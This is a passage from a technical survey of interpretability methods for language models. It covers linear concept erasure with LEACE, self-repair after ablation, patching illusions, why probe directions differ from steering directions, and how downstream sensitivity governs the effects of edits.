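1. It subtracts the overall mean and whitens the activations, which means transforming them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated.
2. It finds the component of each whitened activation that covaries with the label. With two classes this is one direction, and with k classes at most k − 1.
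3. It converts that component back to the original units and subtracts it from the activation.

As a formula, with W for the whitening matrix, W⁺ for its (pseudo)inverse, P for the projection onto the directions found in step 2, and μ for the mean:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

In the example with h = (a, a + y), ablating the difference of means sets the second coordinate to zero, an average squared change of 2. LEACE uses the first coordinate to restore the part of the second that is unrelated to y, which leaves (a, a), an average squared change of 1. On part-of-speech labels in BERT, an older language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still left the labels partly readable.

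In Jiang's experiments, removing one direction would have equalised the class means for parity, and removing five would have done so for permutations, but the erasure removed up to 100 in the small networks and 256 in the large ones. Random subspaces control for the number of dimensions removed, but not for other information in the chosen subspaces. The losses of 0.71 and 0.89 are good evidence that the models rely on something in those subspaces. Repeating the experiment with LEACE would make it clearer how much of that is parity.

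### What later layers can recover

A later layer can use information that no linear probe detects. Suppose y and c are independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and h = (yc, c). The mean activation is (0, 0) for either value of y, so linear probes for y fail. But multiplying the two coordinates gives yc² = y. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a network that stored one variable with a sign set by another, and a later block could undo the sign change. If the only later step had been a linear readout, the output could not have covaried with the erased variable.

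One of Jiang's small Mamba networks looks like a similar case. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe scored 0.514 on parity, barely above chance, yet the network still solved the task. But this happened at the last of its four layers, where little more than the readout follows. Either a final normalisation step made parity readable again, or the new probe missed something that the readout could use.

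Later layers can also rebuild a linear representation of an erased concept. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports using LEACE to erase a quantity related to the spatial extent of astronomical objects. At the edited layer, a refitted probe's R² (the share of the variation it could predict) fell from 0.903 to about zero. After the next block's attention step, it was 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure. At the end of the encoder, it was 0.913, compared with 0.936. The study leaves open whether the model recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one. Either way, the erasure passed the refit test at the edited layer, but by the end of the encoder the concept was almost as linearly predictable as without the erasure.

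For this reason, *LEACE* recommends erasing a concept from every layer in order. The procedure fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the next layer on the result, and fits the next eraser there. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model would not work reliably, because each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer.

Behaviour can also recover. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for single attention heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. It found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the repair was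 incomplete.

Some self-repair comes from components that normally oppose the ablated ones. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports ablating three heads that copy a name into the output. Two other heads normally lower that name's score, and their response to the ablation explained 39% of the self-repair. These studies removed whole heads or layers, so they are indirect evidence about concept directions. They do show that behaviour can stay the same after an ablation even when the removed component had contributed to it.

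### Changing behaviour through a dormant pathway

A change in behaviour can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies patching, which replaces an activation's component along a direction with the component from another input. Its simplest example is a network that copies a number x through three hidden units. The units hold h = (x, 0, x), and the output adds twice the second unit to the third. The output therefore gets x from the third unit alone. The first unit also varies with x but has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call the second unit dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

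The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 has no component in the third unit. With x = 1, the hidden units hold (1, 0, 1). Patching in the component along v from an input of 3 changes them to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, just as if the patch had replaced x itself. Variation in the disconnected first unit has activated the dormant second one. Ablation can also activate the second unit. Removing v from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is −x + x = 0 for every input. The network has lost its function, although the third unit still holds x.

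Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave something to", where the next word should be "Mary". They then patched in activations from sentences with the two names in the opposite order and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. Patching the whole of one MLP layer (a part of the network that processes each token separately) strengthened the preference by 8%. Patching a single direction within that layer removed 46.7% of it, but the effect shrank to 13.5% when they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output. Patching a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, reversing it on average, and most of this effect remained under the same check.

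Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection is partly convincing for the three-unit network, where Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that rotating the hidden coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one. It is less convincing for GPT-2, where editing one direction had a large effect but editing the whole layer containing it had almost none. Whether or not this counts as an illusion, the edit created a signal that the layer does not normally send, so the change in behaviour is poor evidence that the layer normally carries the information.

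### Completeness and selectivity

An ablation may also change behaviour by damaging other concepts. If the directions for two concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.8, ablating one shortens the other to 60% of its length. A different linear edit can delete one and preserve the other exactly, but *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves that any such edit must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine similarity. In this example, the minimum factor is 1.67.

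The size of this damage can change the conclusion of an experiment. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B and measured how well the model then predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The score rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that also equalises the class means but makes larger edits. Random erasure left it at 0.69. Both methods remove the linear information about the label, so presumably much of the further rise under SAL comes from damage to other information. A researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

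Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose measuring both sides of the problem. Completeness is how thoroughly an edit changes the target concept, and selectivity is how little it changes others. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different quantity.) Both measures use validation probes, which Canby and colleagues train on separate data from the probes that guide the edit. For removing a concept with k possible values,

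completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) × δ

where δ is the total variation distance between the validation probe's probabilities and an even split. If the probe gives 90% to "plural" and 10% to "singular" after the edit, δ is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus a rescaled distance between the probe's probabilities for another concept before and after the edit. The harmonic mean of the two gives a single score, reliability, which is low if either part is low.

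Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using sentences in which the verb must agree with a singular or plural subject. The target concept was the subject's number, and the other concept was the number of a distracting noun just before the verb. At the last layer, iterative nullspace projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep uses the same kind of classifiers but pushes activations to the opposite class instead of removing the component. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

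Removal could still pass a refit test despite its low completeness. Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes only on unedited activations, and the probes that produced these scores were small neural networks, which can also detect nonlinear traces. Every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so an activation without that information is unlike any in the training data. The probes' confident predictions may reflect this mismatch, as Canby and colleagues themselves suggest. Edits that swap one value for another avoid the problem, because sentences with the opposite value exist.

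A refit test can likewise show that a concept is intact after an edit that can affect the model's output. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) studies soft filters, which shrink some components without deleting them. A new probe can compensate with larger weights, and across three models and seven targets its average AUROC was 0.928 both with and without the filter. The model's later layers can't adjust in this way because their weights stay fixed, so the filter could still change what the model writes.

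## Why can a concept be easy to read and still have no effect?

A probe needs only a statistical link between activations and labels, and that link may come from something other than the concept. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, a probe for parts of speech could rely on how common each word is. Even if the model represents the concept, later layers may never use it.

Probe scores can also fail to show which layer to edit, as Billa and Jiang found. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives another example, from Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images. A probe restricted to a single vision-language axis scored well at every layer from 0 to 15, but editing along that axis had its largest effect at layer 5.

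The effect also depends on which direction is edited. Many directions at the same layer can separate the same two classes, and the ones that separate them best may be poor ones to edit.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers to tell what a person was doing from brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes between a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, and a pattern, the way the signal shows up in those measurements.

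Their simplest example has two channels. The first records a signal plus interference from the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and the second records only the heartbeat, x₂ = d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers s exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). But the signal appears only in the first channel, so its pattern is (1, 0). A surgeon who used the filter's weights to decide where to cut might remove tissue unrelated to the signal.

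A researcher who ablates a probe's direction can make a similar mistake, as in the example from *LEACE*. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the classes differ only in the first coordinate. The Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), so it gives twice as much weight to the second coordinate, which carries no class information but helps cancel the noise in the first. Ablating this direction would leave 89% of the gap between the class means, and a new probe would still have an AUROC of 0.97.

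To convert a filter w into its pattern, Haufe and colleagues multiply it by the pooled covariance matrix, Σ. As with a least-squares probe, this turns the Fisher discriminant back into the difference of means. To see why, let Δμ be the difference of means, Σ_W the within-class covariance, and π the share of positive examples. The pooled covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the classes:

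Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ

Multiplying this by the discriminant, w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, gives

Σw = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ] Δμ

The expression in square brackets is a single number, so Σw points along Δμ, the direction whose ablation makes the class means equal.

Whether the filter or the pattern is better for steering depends on what the later layers compute, so we have to test it experimentally. Moving along the pattern changes an activation in the way the concept does, but this doesn't always have the larger effect on later layers. In the two-channel example, suppose we move the activation by a distance of 1. If a later layer computes x₁ − x₂, moving along the filter changes its result by 1.41 and moving along the pattern changes it by 1. If the later layer uses only x₁, the filter changes its result by 0.71 and the pattern still changes it by 1.

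The direction found by a logistic probe and the difference of means may differ more when a concept is weakly encoded. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, their cosine similarity was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases because it is optimised to tell the classes apart. That supports using the probe to read a concept, but it is not evidence that the probe's direction steers the model better.

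### Why ordinary probes put weight on quiet directions

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain how training can give a probe a direction that has almost no effect on the model. They study regression probes, which predict a number such as a birth year. An ordinary least-squares probe minimises the squared prediction error, and a ridge probe adds λ‖w‖², a penalty on large weights.

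The derivation uses principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other along which the activations are uncorrelated. In these coordinates, the error splits into a separate problem for each direction. For one direction, let zⱼ be the component of example j and fⱼ its target value, both with their averages subtracted. The probe's weight w on this direction minimises

Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

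Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of examples, n, gives

w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)

For an ordinary probe, λ is 0, so the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. Even if a direction is unrelated to the target, its covariance with the target in a sample of size n will typically be about σ_zσ_f/√n in magnitude, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component along that direction and of the target. Dividing by the variance, σ_z², gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero.

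Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A useful direction with a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target has a covariance of 1 with it, so its weight is 1/4 = 0.25. An unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a chance covariance of about 0.00011, so its weight is about 1.1, more than four times as large. A ridge penalty of λ = 10,000 adds λ/n = 1.25 to each variance, which reduces the useful direction's weight to 0.19 and the unrelated direction's to about 0.00009.

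A direction can have a large weight and still contribute little to the prediction. Each direction reduces the squared error by a share equal to its squared correlation with the target, which is 25% for the useful direction and about 0.01% for the unrelated one. A few quiet directions can therefore determine where the probe's weight vector points while adding almost nothing to its accuracy. Thousands of them together can add a lot of apparent accuracy, which is how an ordinary probe overfits.

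### The birth-year experiment

Emneby and colleagues tested this account on Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts that gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19". They trained probes on the activation at the last token of the name in layer 8. To test a direction, they took a prompt about one person and replaced the activation's component along the direction with the component from a prompt about a second person. They then computed the average decade implied by the model's probabilities for the next digit. The intervention error is the mean squared difference between this average and the second person's birth decade.

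The probes were compared with a direction from distributed alignment search, the method Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment. The method starts with a random unit vector and takes the model's activations on two inputs. It replaces the first activation's component along the vector with the second's, then measures how far the output is from what it should be for the second input. Gradient descent adjusts the vector to reduce this error. The training does not optimize for how easily the concept can be read from the direction.

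Emneby and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a small four-layer transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. A perfect predictor would track the probability of each hidden state, and they trained probes to read these probabilities. They could calculate the right output for any set of probabilities, so they could check exactly what an intervention should do.

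| Model | Direction | Reading error | Intervention error | Variance along direction | Angle to distributed alignment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Distributed alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |
| Small transformer | Ordinary probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
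| Small transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |

In Llama, the ordinary probe has the lowest reading error, but intervening with it gives an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the activation alone. The distributed alignment direction has the lowest intervention error, 6.4, and the highest reading error, 0.689. Emneby and colleagues scaled the birth years to have a variance of 1, so this reading error means that the direction accounts for only 31% of the variation. The intervention error corresponds to a typical miss of about 2.5 decades, so even the best direction gives only partial control.

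However, the reading errors in the table come from the same prompts that Emneby and colleagues used to fit the probes, which makes the ordinary probe look more accurate than it is. When they fitted the probes on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Overfitting can explain the ordinary probe's whole increase, because least squares with 4,096 weights and 6,400 examples should have an error on new data about 1/(1 − 4,096/6,400)² = 7.7 times its error on the fitting data. On new prompts, the ridge probe was better at both reading and intervention, so choosing the probe with the lower held-out error would have selected it.

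The small transformer is stronger evidence that a direction can be good for reading a concept but useless for intervening on it. On held-out sequences, the ordinary probe's reading error was 0.00043, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe, but steering with the ordinary probe had almost no effect on the output. An ordinary train-test split would not have revealed this problem, because the probe was accurate on held-out data. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight.

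These failures happened partly because the edits were very small. A swap moves an activation by the difference between two inputs' components along the direction. In Llama, the variance along the ordinary probe's direction is about 180 times smaller than along the ridge probe's, so a typical swap moves the activation about 13 times less. Ablating the direction would change the activations little for the same reason, as in Jiang's Mamba model. Low variance alone could therefore explain much of the result, regardless of how the later layers would respond to a larger edit.

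The ridge probe doesn't succeed simply by choosing the directions with the most variance. It gives little weight to the largest principal component in Llama, which has a variance of 25,570. As λ grows, the weight formula makes the probe's direction approach the covariance between the activations and the target, so a direction unrelated to the target gets little weight however much the activations vary along it.

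Emneby and colleagues tried about a dozen values of λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention error. Values above that increased the error. Their theory explains why an ordinary probe can go wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that a ridge probe will find a direction the model uses. The theory also covers only regression probes, while most probes for concepts are logistic.

### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

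A direction can also seem better for steering because the researcher pushes harder along it. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions at strengths that caused the same amount of unwanted change. They measured how much steering changed the model's next-token probabilities after 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

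Their directions form a family:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, λI dominates the bracket and w_λ points along the difference of means. When λ is small, the within-class covariance dominates and w_λ approaches the Fisher discriminant, if there are enough examples for the covariance matrix to be invertible. For a binary label, increasing the penalty on a ridge probe produces the same family of directions. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

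One experiment tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how strongly the model preferred a true answer to the best false one. For sentiment, each prompt was a review cut short and followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the odds of a positive word coming next.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the directions near λ = τ were best for reading the concept, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means when their side effects were equal.

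A simple calculation explains most of this pattern. If the model responds only to the part of the push that lies along the difference of means, the steering effect should be proportional to the strength of the push times the cosine between its direction and the difference of means. Near the reading optimum, this cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for the difference of means, so the predicted effect is weak. The calculation correctly located the steering optimum in all six cases, but it underestimated the effects in Gemma and some of those for sentiment.

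Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for reading. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference of means did not steer at all. They compared the range of directions that were about equally good for reading with the range that were about equally good for steering, and counted a combination even if the two ranges overlapped, as they did in four of the 59. The 60 combinations come from only three models and two concepts, so they are far from being 60 independent tests.

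The steering effect lost by choosing the best direction for reading varies more than one would guess from the count of 59. For sentiment, that direction steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the difference of means. These results were partly due to mismatched texts, because the probe had read up to 120 words of each review while the steering prompt contained only the first 24. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at τ then had only 22% to 54% of the effect of the difference of means, so the conflict between reading and steering was clearer with matched texts.

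Matching the texts had the opposite result for truthfulness in Gemma. The direction at τ steered 30% better than the difference of means, mainly because the latter had lost two thirds of its effect. The best λ for steering was still larger than the best λ for reading, but the difference of means was no longer a good choice.

A third concept showed less conflict. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards answering "I don't know" and counted how many of their uncertain wrong answers became abstentions. In Llama, the probe's direction raised the abstention rate by 32 percentage points and the difference of means by 44. The increases were 28 and 30 points in Qwen, and both were 18 points in Gemma.

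The main result, that steering favours a larger λ than reading does, also held in four of the six combinations when the intervention rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding a multiple of it. In the other two, both for sentiment, the rotation was too weak to reach the side-effect budget, so no comparison was possible. The budget limits side effects only on neutral text, and two directions with the same effect there may disrupt the task by different amounts.

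There is good evidence that the best direction for reading a concept differs from the best one for steering it in these models, but much less evidence that the difference of means always steers best.

### Which parts of a probe's direction the model uses

Even a direction that does affect behaviour may contain parts that matter only to the probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took such a direction apart with a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

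h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is on the current text. Training keeps most fᵢ at zero for any given text, in the hope that each feature will be interpretable. The autoencoder in this experiment had 16,384 features for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations, so it missed some of their content.

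Tiwari and colleagues gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A truth direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the features by how closely dᵢ aligned with this direction, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in fᵢ. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

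They then ablated groups of features by subtracting their contributions, fᵢdᵢ, from the activation. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. The gap in changed answers was smaller when they ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, with the shared features changing 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%.

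The experiment shows that alignment with the probe is a poor guide to which features carry the truth direction's effect. Alignment does not account for how active a feature is, and a rarely active feature contributes little to an activation, however closely its direction matches the probe's. The experiment does not show that an accurate probe had found an inert direction, because ablating the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by combining alignment with activity, ablating them changed almost as many answers, 17.6%. Only three of these features were among the 16 most aligned. Sensitivity alone was no better than alignment alone, since ablating the top 16 features by sensitivity changed just 5.4% of answers.

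The experiment covers one model at one layer. In one run of 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the ablation made the model more inclined to answer "False" without making it more honest.

A feature can also predict an answer mainly because other things vary along with it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measures how much an answer's log-probability rises with a feature across prompts. It compares this with a gradient-based estimate of how much pushing the activation along that feature would change the log-probability. For features picked by a discovery score, the estimated effect was only a few percent of what the relationship across prompts suggested.

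Tiwari and colleagues also tried logistic probes, but left them out of the main experiment because their weights depended too much on the strength of the penalty. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at all four strengths they tried, but only about four of the 30 features with the most weight under the strongest penalty were also in the top 30 with no penalty. Very different directions can therefore have almost identical scores, and a researcher can raise a score by switching to a direction that makes the intervention worse. Even when the difference of means separates a concept poorly, a probe's better separation is not enough reason to edit along its direction instead.

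## How can a poorly separated concept still be changed?

A concept can have a large effect on a model's output even when its two classes overlap heavily, because later layers may amplify a small difference between them. Ablating the concept's direction can then remove that large effect. Poor separation still matters, because the ablation also removes variation unrelated to the concept and because a weak direction is harder to estimate.

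### An illustration with one direction

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a concept affects the output only through the component along one direction, v, and the output depends on this component linearly:

f(h) = b(h·v) + c

Here f(h) is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", b is the downstream sensitivity, and c is everything else that affects the output. f(h) is measured in logits, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of "yes" over "no" by about 2.7.

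The concept changes the average output by b(m₊ − m₋), where b is the output's sensitivity to the component h·v, and m₊ and m₋ are the averages of that component over texts with and without the concept. Ablation sets h·v to zero for every text, so it removes the whole change. The separation d′ is the size of the gap m₊ − m₋ divided by the spread within each class. Since the change in output depends on b and not on the spread, a concept with a low d′ can still have a large effect on the average output.

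| | Gap | Spread | Sensitivity | d′ | AUROC | Output difference that ablation removes | Unrelated output variation that ablation removes (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 2 logits | 4 logits |
| Case B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.9998 | 0.01 logits | 0.002 logits |

In case A, the direction separates the classes poorly, but the concept adds 2 logits to the average output, enough to raise the probability of "yes" from 27% to 73%. Ablation removes this difference. In case B, the direction separates the classes almost perfectly, but ablating it changes the odds of "yes" by only about 1%.

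In case A, ablating the poorly separated direction also removes variation unrelated to the concept. Within each class, the component has a standard deviation of 2, which the later layers turn into 4 logits of variation. If the classes are equally common, the concept accounts for d′²/(d′² + 4) of the variance along the direction, which is 6% in case A and 86% in case B. Ablating a direction with a poor score is therefore more likely to have side effects. Some of the lost variation may be harmless noise, but some may be information that the model uses for other purposes.

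LEACE can restore the unrelated variation to the extent that other coordinates share it. If none do, any linear edit that closes the gap must remove all of that variation. Steering preserves the variation because adding 1 along v in case A raises every text's output by the same 2 logits.

Ablation can also shift all outputs together. If the average components in case A were 10 and 11, ablation would lower the average outputs of the two classes by 20 and 22 logits. This would still remove the 2-logit difference between the classes, but the model might answer "no" to everything. LEACE avoids this by moving activations towards the overall mean instead of zero.

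*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) measured a side effect of this kind while studying language models' failures on medical tasks. For one type of failure, the paper reports that 88% of the contrastive signal overlapped with computation relevant to the task. Erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. A direction can overlap with other information even when it separates its own classes well, so a good separation score doesn't rule out such damage.

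There is also some evidence from steering that directions with a strong effect on the output cause more interference. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, compared steering in high-variance and low-variance directions and found more interference from the high-variance ones in four of five models. However, they measured variance across the rows of the matrix that scores the next token, not across activations, so their high-variance directions are those that change many tokens' scores by a lot. The comparison therefore covers how sensitive the output is to a direction but not how widely activations spread along it, and the side effect in case A depends on both.

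### Small signals that a network uses

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify inputs separately by an easy feature, which is a linear function of the input, and by a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network classified new inputs perfectly on both, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activations and the hard one only about 5%.

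If both values of each feature are equally common, these percentages correspond to an S of at least 2 for the easy feature and about 0.46 for the hard one. Ranking the features by S would suggest that the hard one matters much less, although the network's task depends on both. But the final step is a linear classifier that makes no errors on the hard feature, so d′ must be high along the direction the classifier uses. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network can rely on a concept with a low S, but it isn't good evidence that a network can rely on a concept whose d′ is low in every direction.

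The difference in variance arises partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned earlier take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Nonlinear features can also take several forms that no linear transformation converts into one another, which spreads their variance over more dimensions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the original study, warns that sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias because their training rewards them for reconstructing high-variance features. A concept the model uses could therefore be missing from the autoencoder's dictionary.

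Variance is a poor guide to importance in language models too. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after the third block, but keeping only those two ruined the model's predictions. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained steering vectors and found that only 1% to 2% of their squared length lay in the tenth of directions with the most activation variance, compared with about 10% for a random vector. The ordinary probes that Emneby and colleagues tested also pointed along low-variance directions but had almost no effect, so low variance alone doesn't tell us whether a direction will work.

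A direction can also steer a model without any obvious link to the words the model then produces. Function vectors make a model carry out a particular task when a researcher adds them to its activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found some that steered models with over 90% accuracy, even though applying the model's final scoring step to the vectors gave incoherent sets of tokens. The later layers evidently turned these vectors into the right answers. The paper tested decoding with this scoring step rather than a trained probe, so the result doesn't show that the classes overlapped.

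Sensitivity also varies in real networks, unlike in the one-direction illustration. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotated activations towards various directions and recorded the smallest angle at which the downstream response passed a threshold. Small rotations can have little effect, and the models were more sensitive along some directions than others. Removing a small gap might therefore do nothing even if a strong push along the same direction changes the output, so a successful steering experiment is limited evidence about ablation.

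### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, divide downstream sensitivity into three factors. The output they study is the total probability of tokens associated with a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. If an edit adds a small vector v to an activation, this probability changes by approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

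The matrix J converts a small change in the activation into a change in every token's score. The vector r has a 1 for each token associated with the concept and a 0 for every other. The standard deviation σ and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, weighting each token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the edit affects the model's output overall. The second, responsiveness, is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability the model already gives the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when q is 50% but only 0.03 when q is 0.1%. The third, alignment, measures whether the edit raises the scores of the concept's tokens rather than those of other tokens. It is negative when the edit suppresses the concept.

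Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at five depths in each. GPT-4.1-mini completed openings such as "The main takeaway is" to produce sentences that expressed a concept and neutral ones. The researchers computed difference-of-means and probe directions from 243 sentences of each kind. Any token that appeared in the concept's sentences but never in the neutral ones counted as a concept token. This definition is rough because many ordinary words will be missing from 243 neutral sentences by chance.

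They found that capacity was concentrated in few directions. At any one point in a text, the median effective number of sensitive directions was 23 to 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. These directions changed with the context. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports roughly uniform sensitivity across GPT-2's 768 dimensions, but it averaged over tokens, which could hide a small set of sensitive directions that differs from token to token.

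Difference-of-means directions had 90% more capacity than random ones, and probe directions had 38% more. Responsiveness limited both learned and random directions. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely.

Alignment also depended on the context. Shafran and Geva added a direction for green at different tokens of the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The final token had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The first-order effect on the probability of answering "green" was 3.2 times larger at that word than at the final token. In general, the best direction for promoting a concept in one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another.

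Their main experiment used 16,000 passages of web text. They added each concept's difference of means at one of the last eight tokens and measured how much the probability of the concept's tokens changed at the final position. For each factor, they compared the top quarter of cases with the bottom quarter. Relative to cases where all three factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, making the concept's tokens less likely. When all three factors were low, the effect was close to zero.

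These reductions follow partly from the math, since the first-order effect is the product of the three factors. The experiment adds evidence that the factors vary widely between contexts and that the approximation remains useful for actual edits. It also helps explain how one direction, with one separation score, can have a strong effect on some texts and the opposite effect on others.

Shafran and Geva then used capacity to improve probes by training a logistic probe for each concept and layer that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. They graded steered text for fluency and how clearly it expressed the concept. The median improvement over ordinary probes was 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what the ordinary probes had learned was therefore unnecessary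 for detecting the concept and unhelpful for steering it. The restricted probes often performed about as well as the difference of means, so the restriction mainly corrects a weakness of probes.

Choosing where in the text to steer also helped. At each step, they calculated the first-order effect of steering at every earlier position and steered only at the best quarter. This beat steering at the same number of random positions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average.

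All of these experiments add a direction rather than ablate one, and most of the concepts were easy to detect. An ablation can also be too large an edit for a first-order approximation to be accurate. The work is strong evidence that downstream sensitivity varies for reasons that a separation score does not measure, but it doesn't directly show that ablating a weakly encoded concept works.

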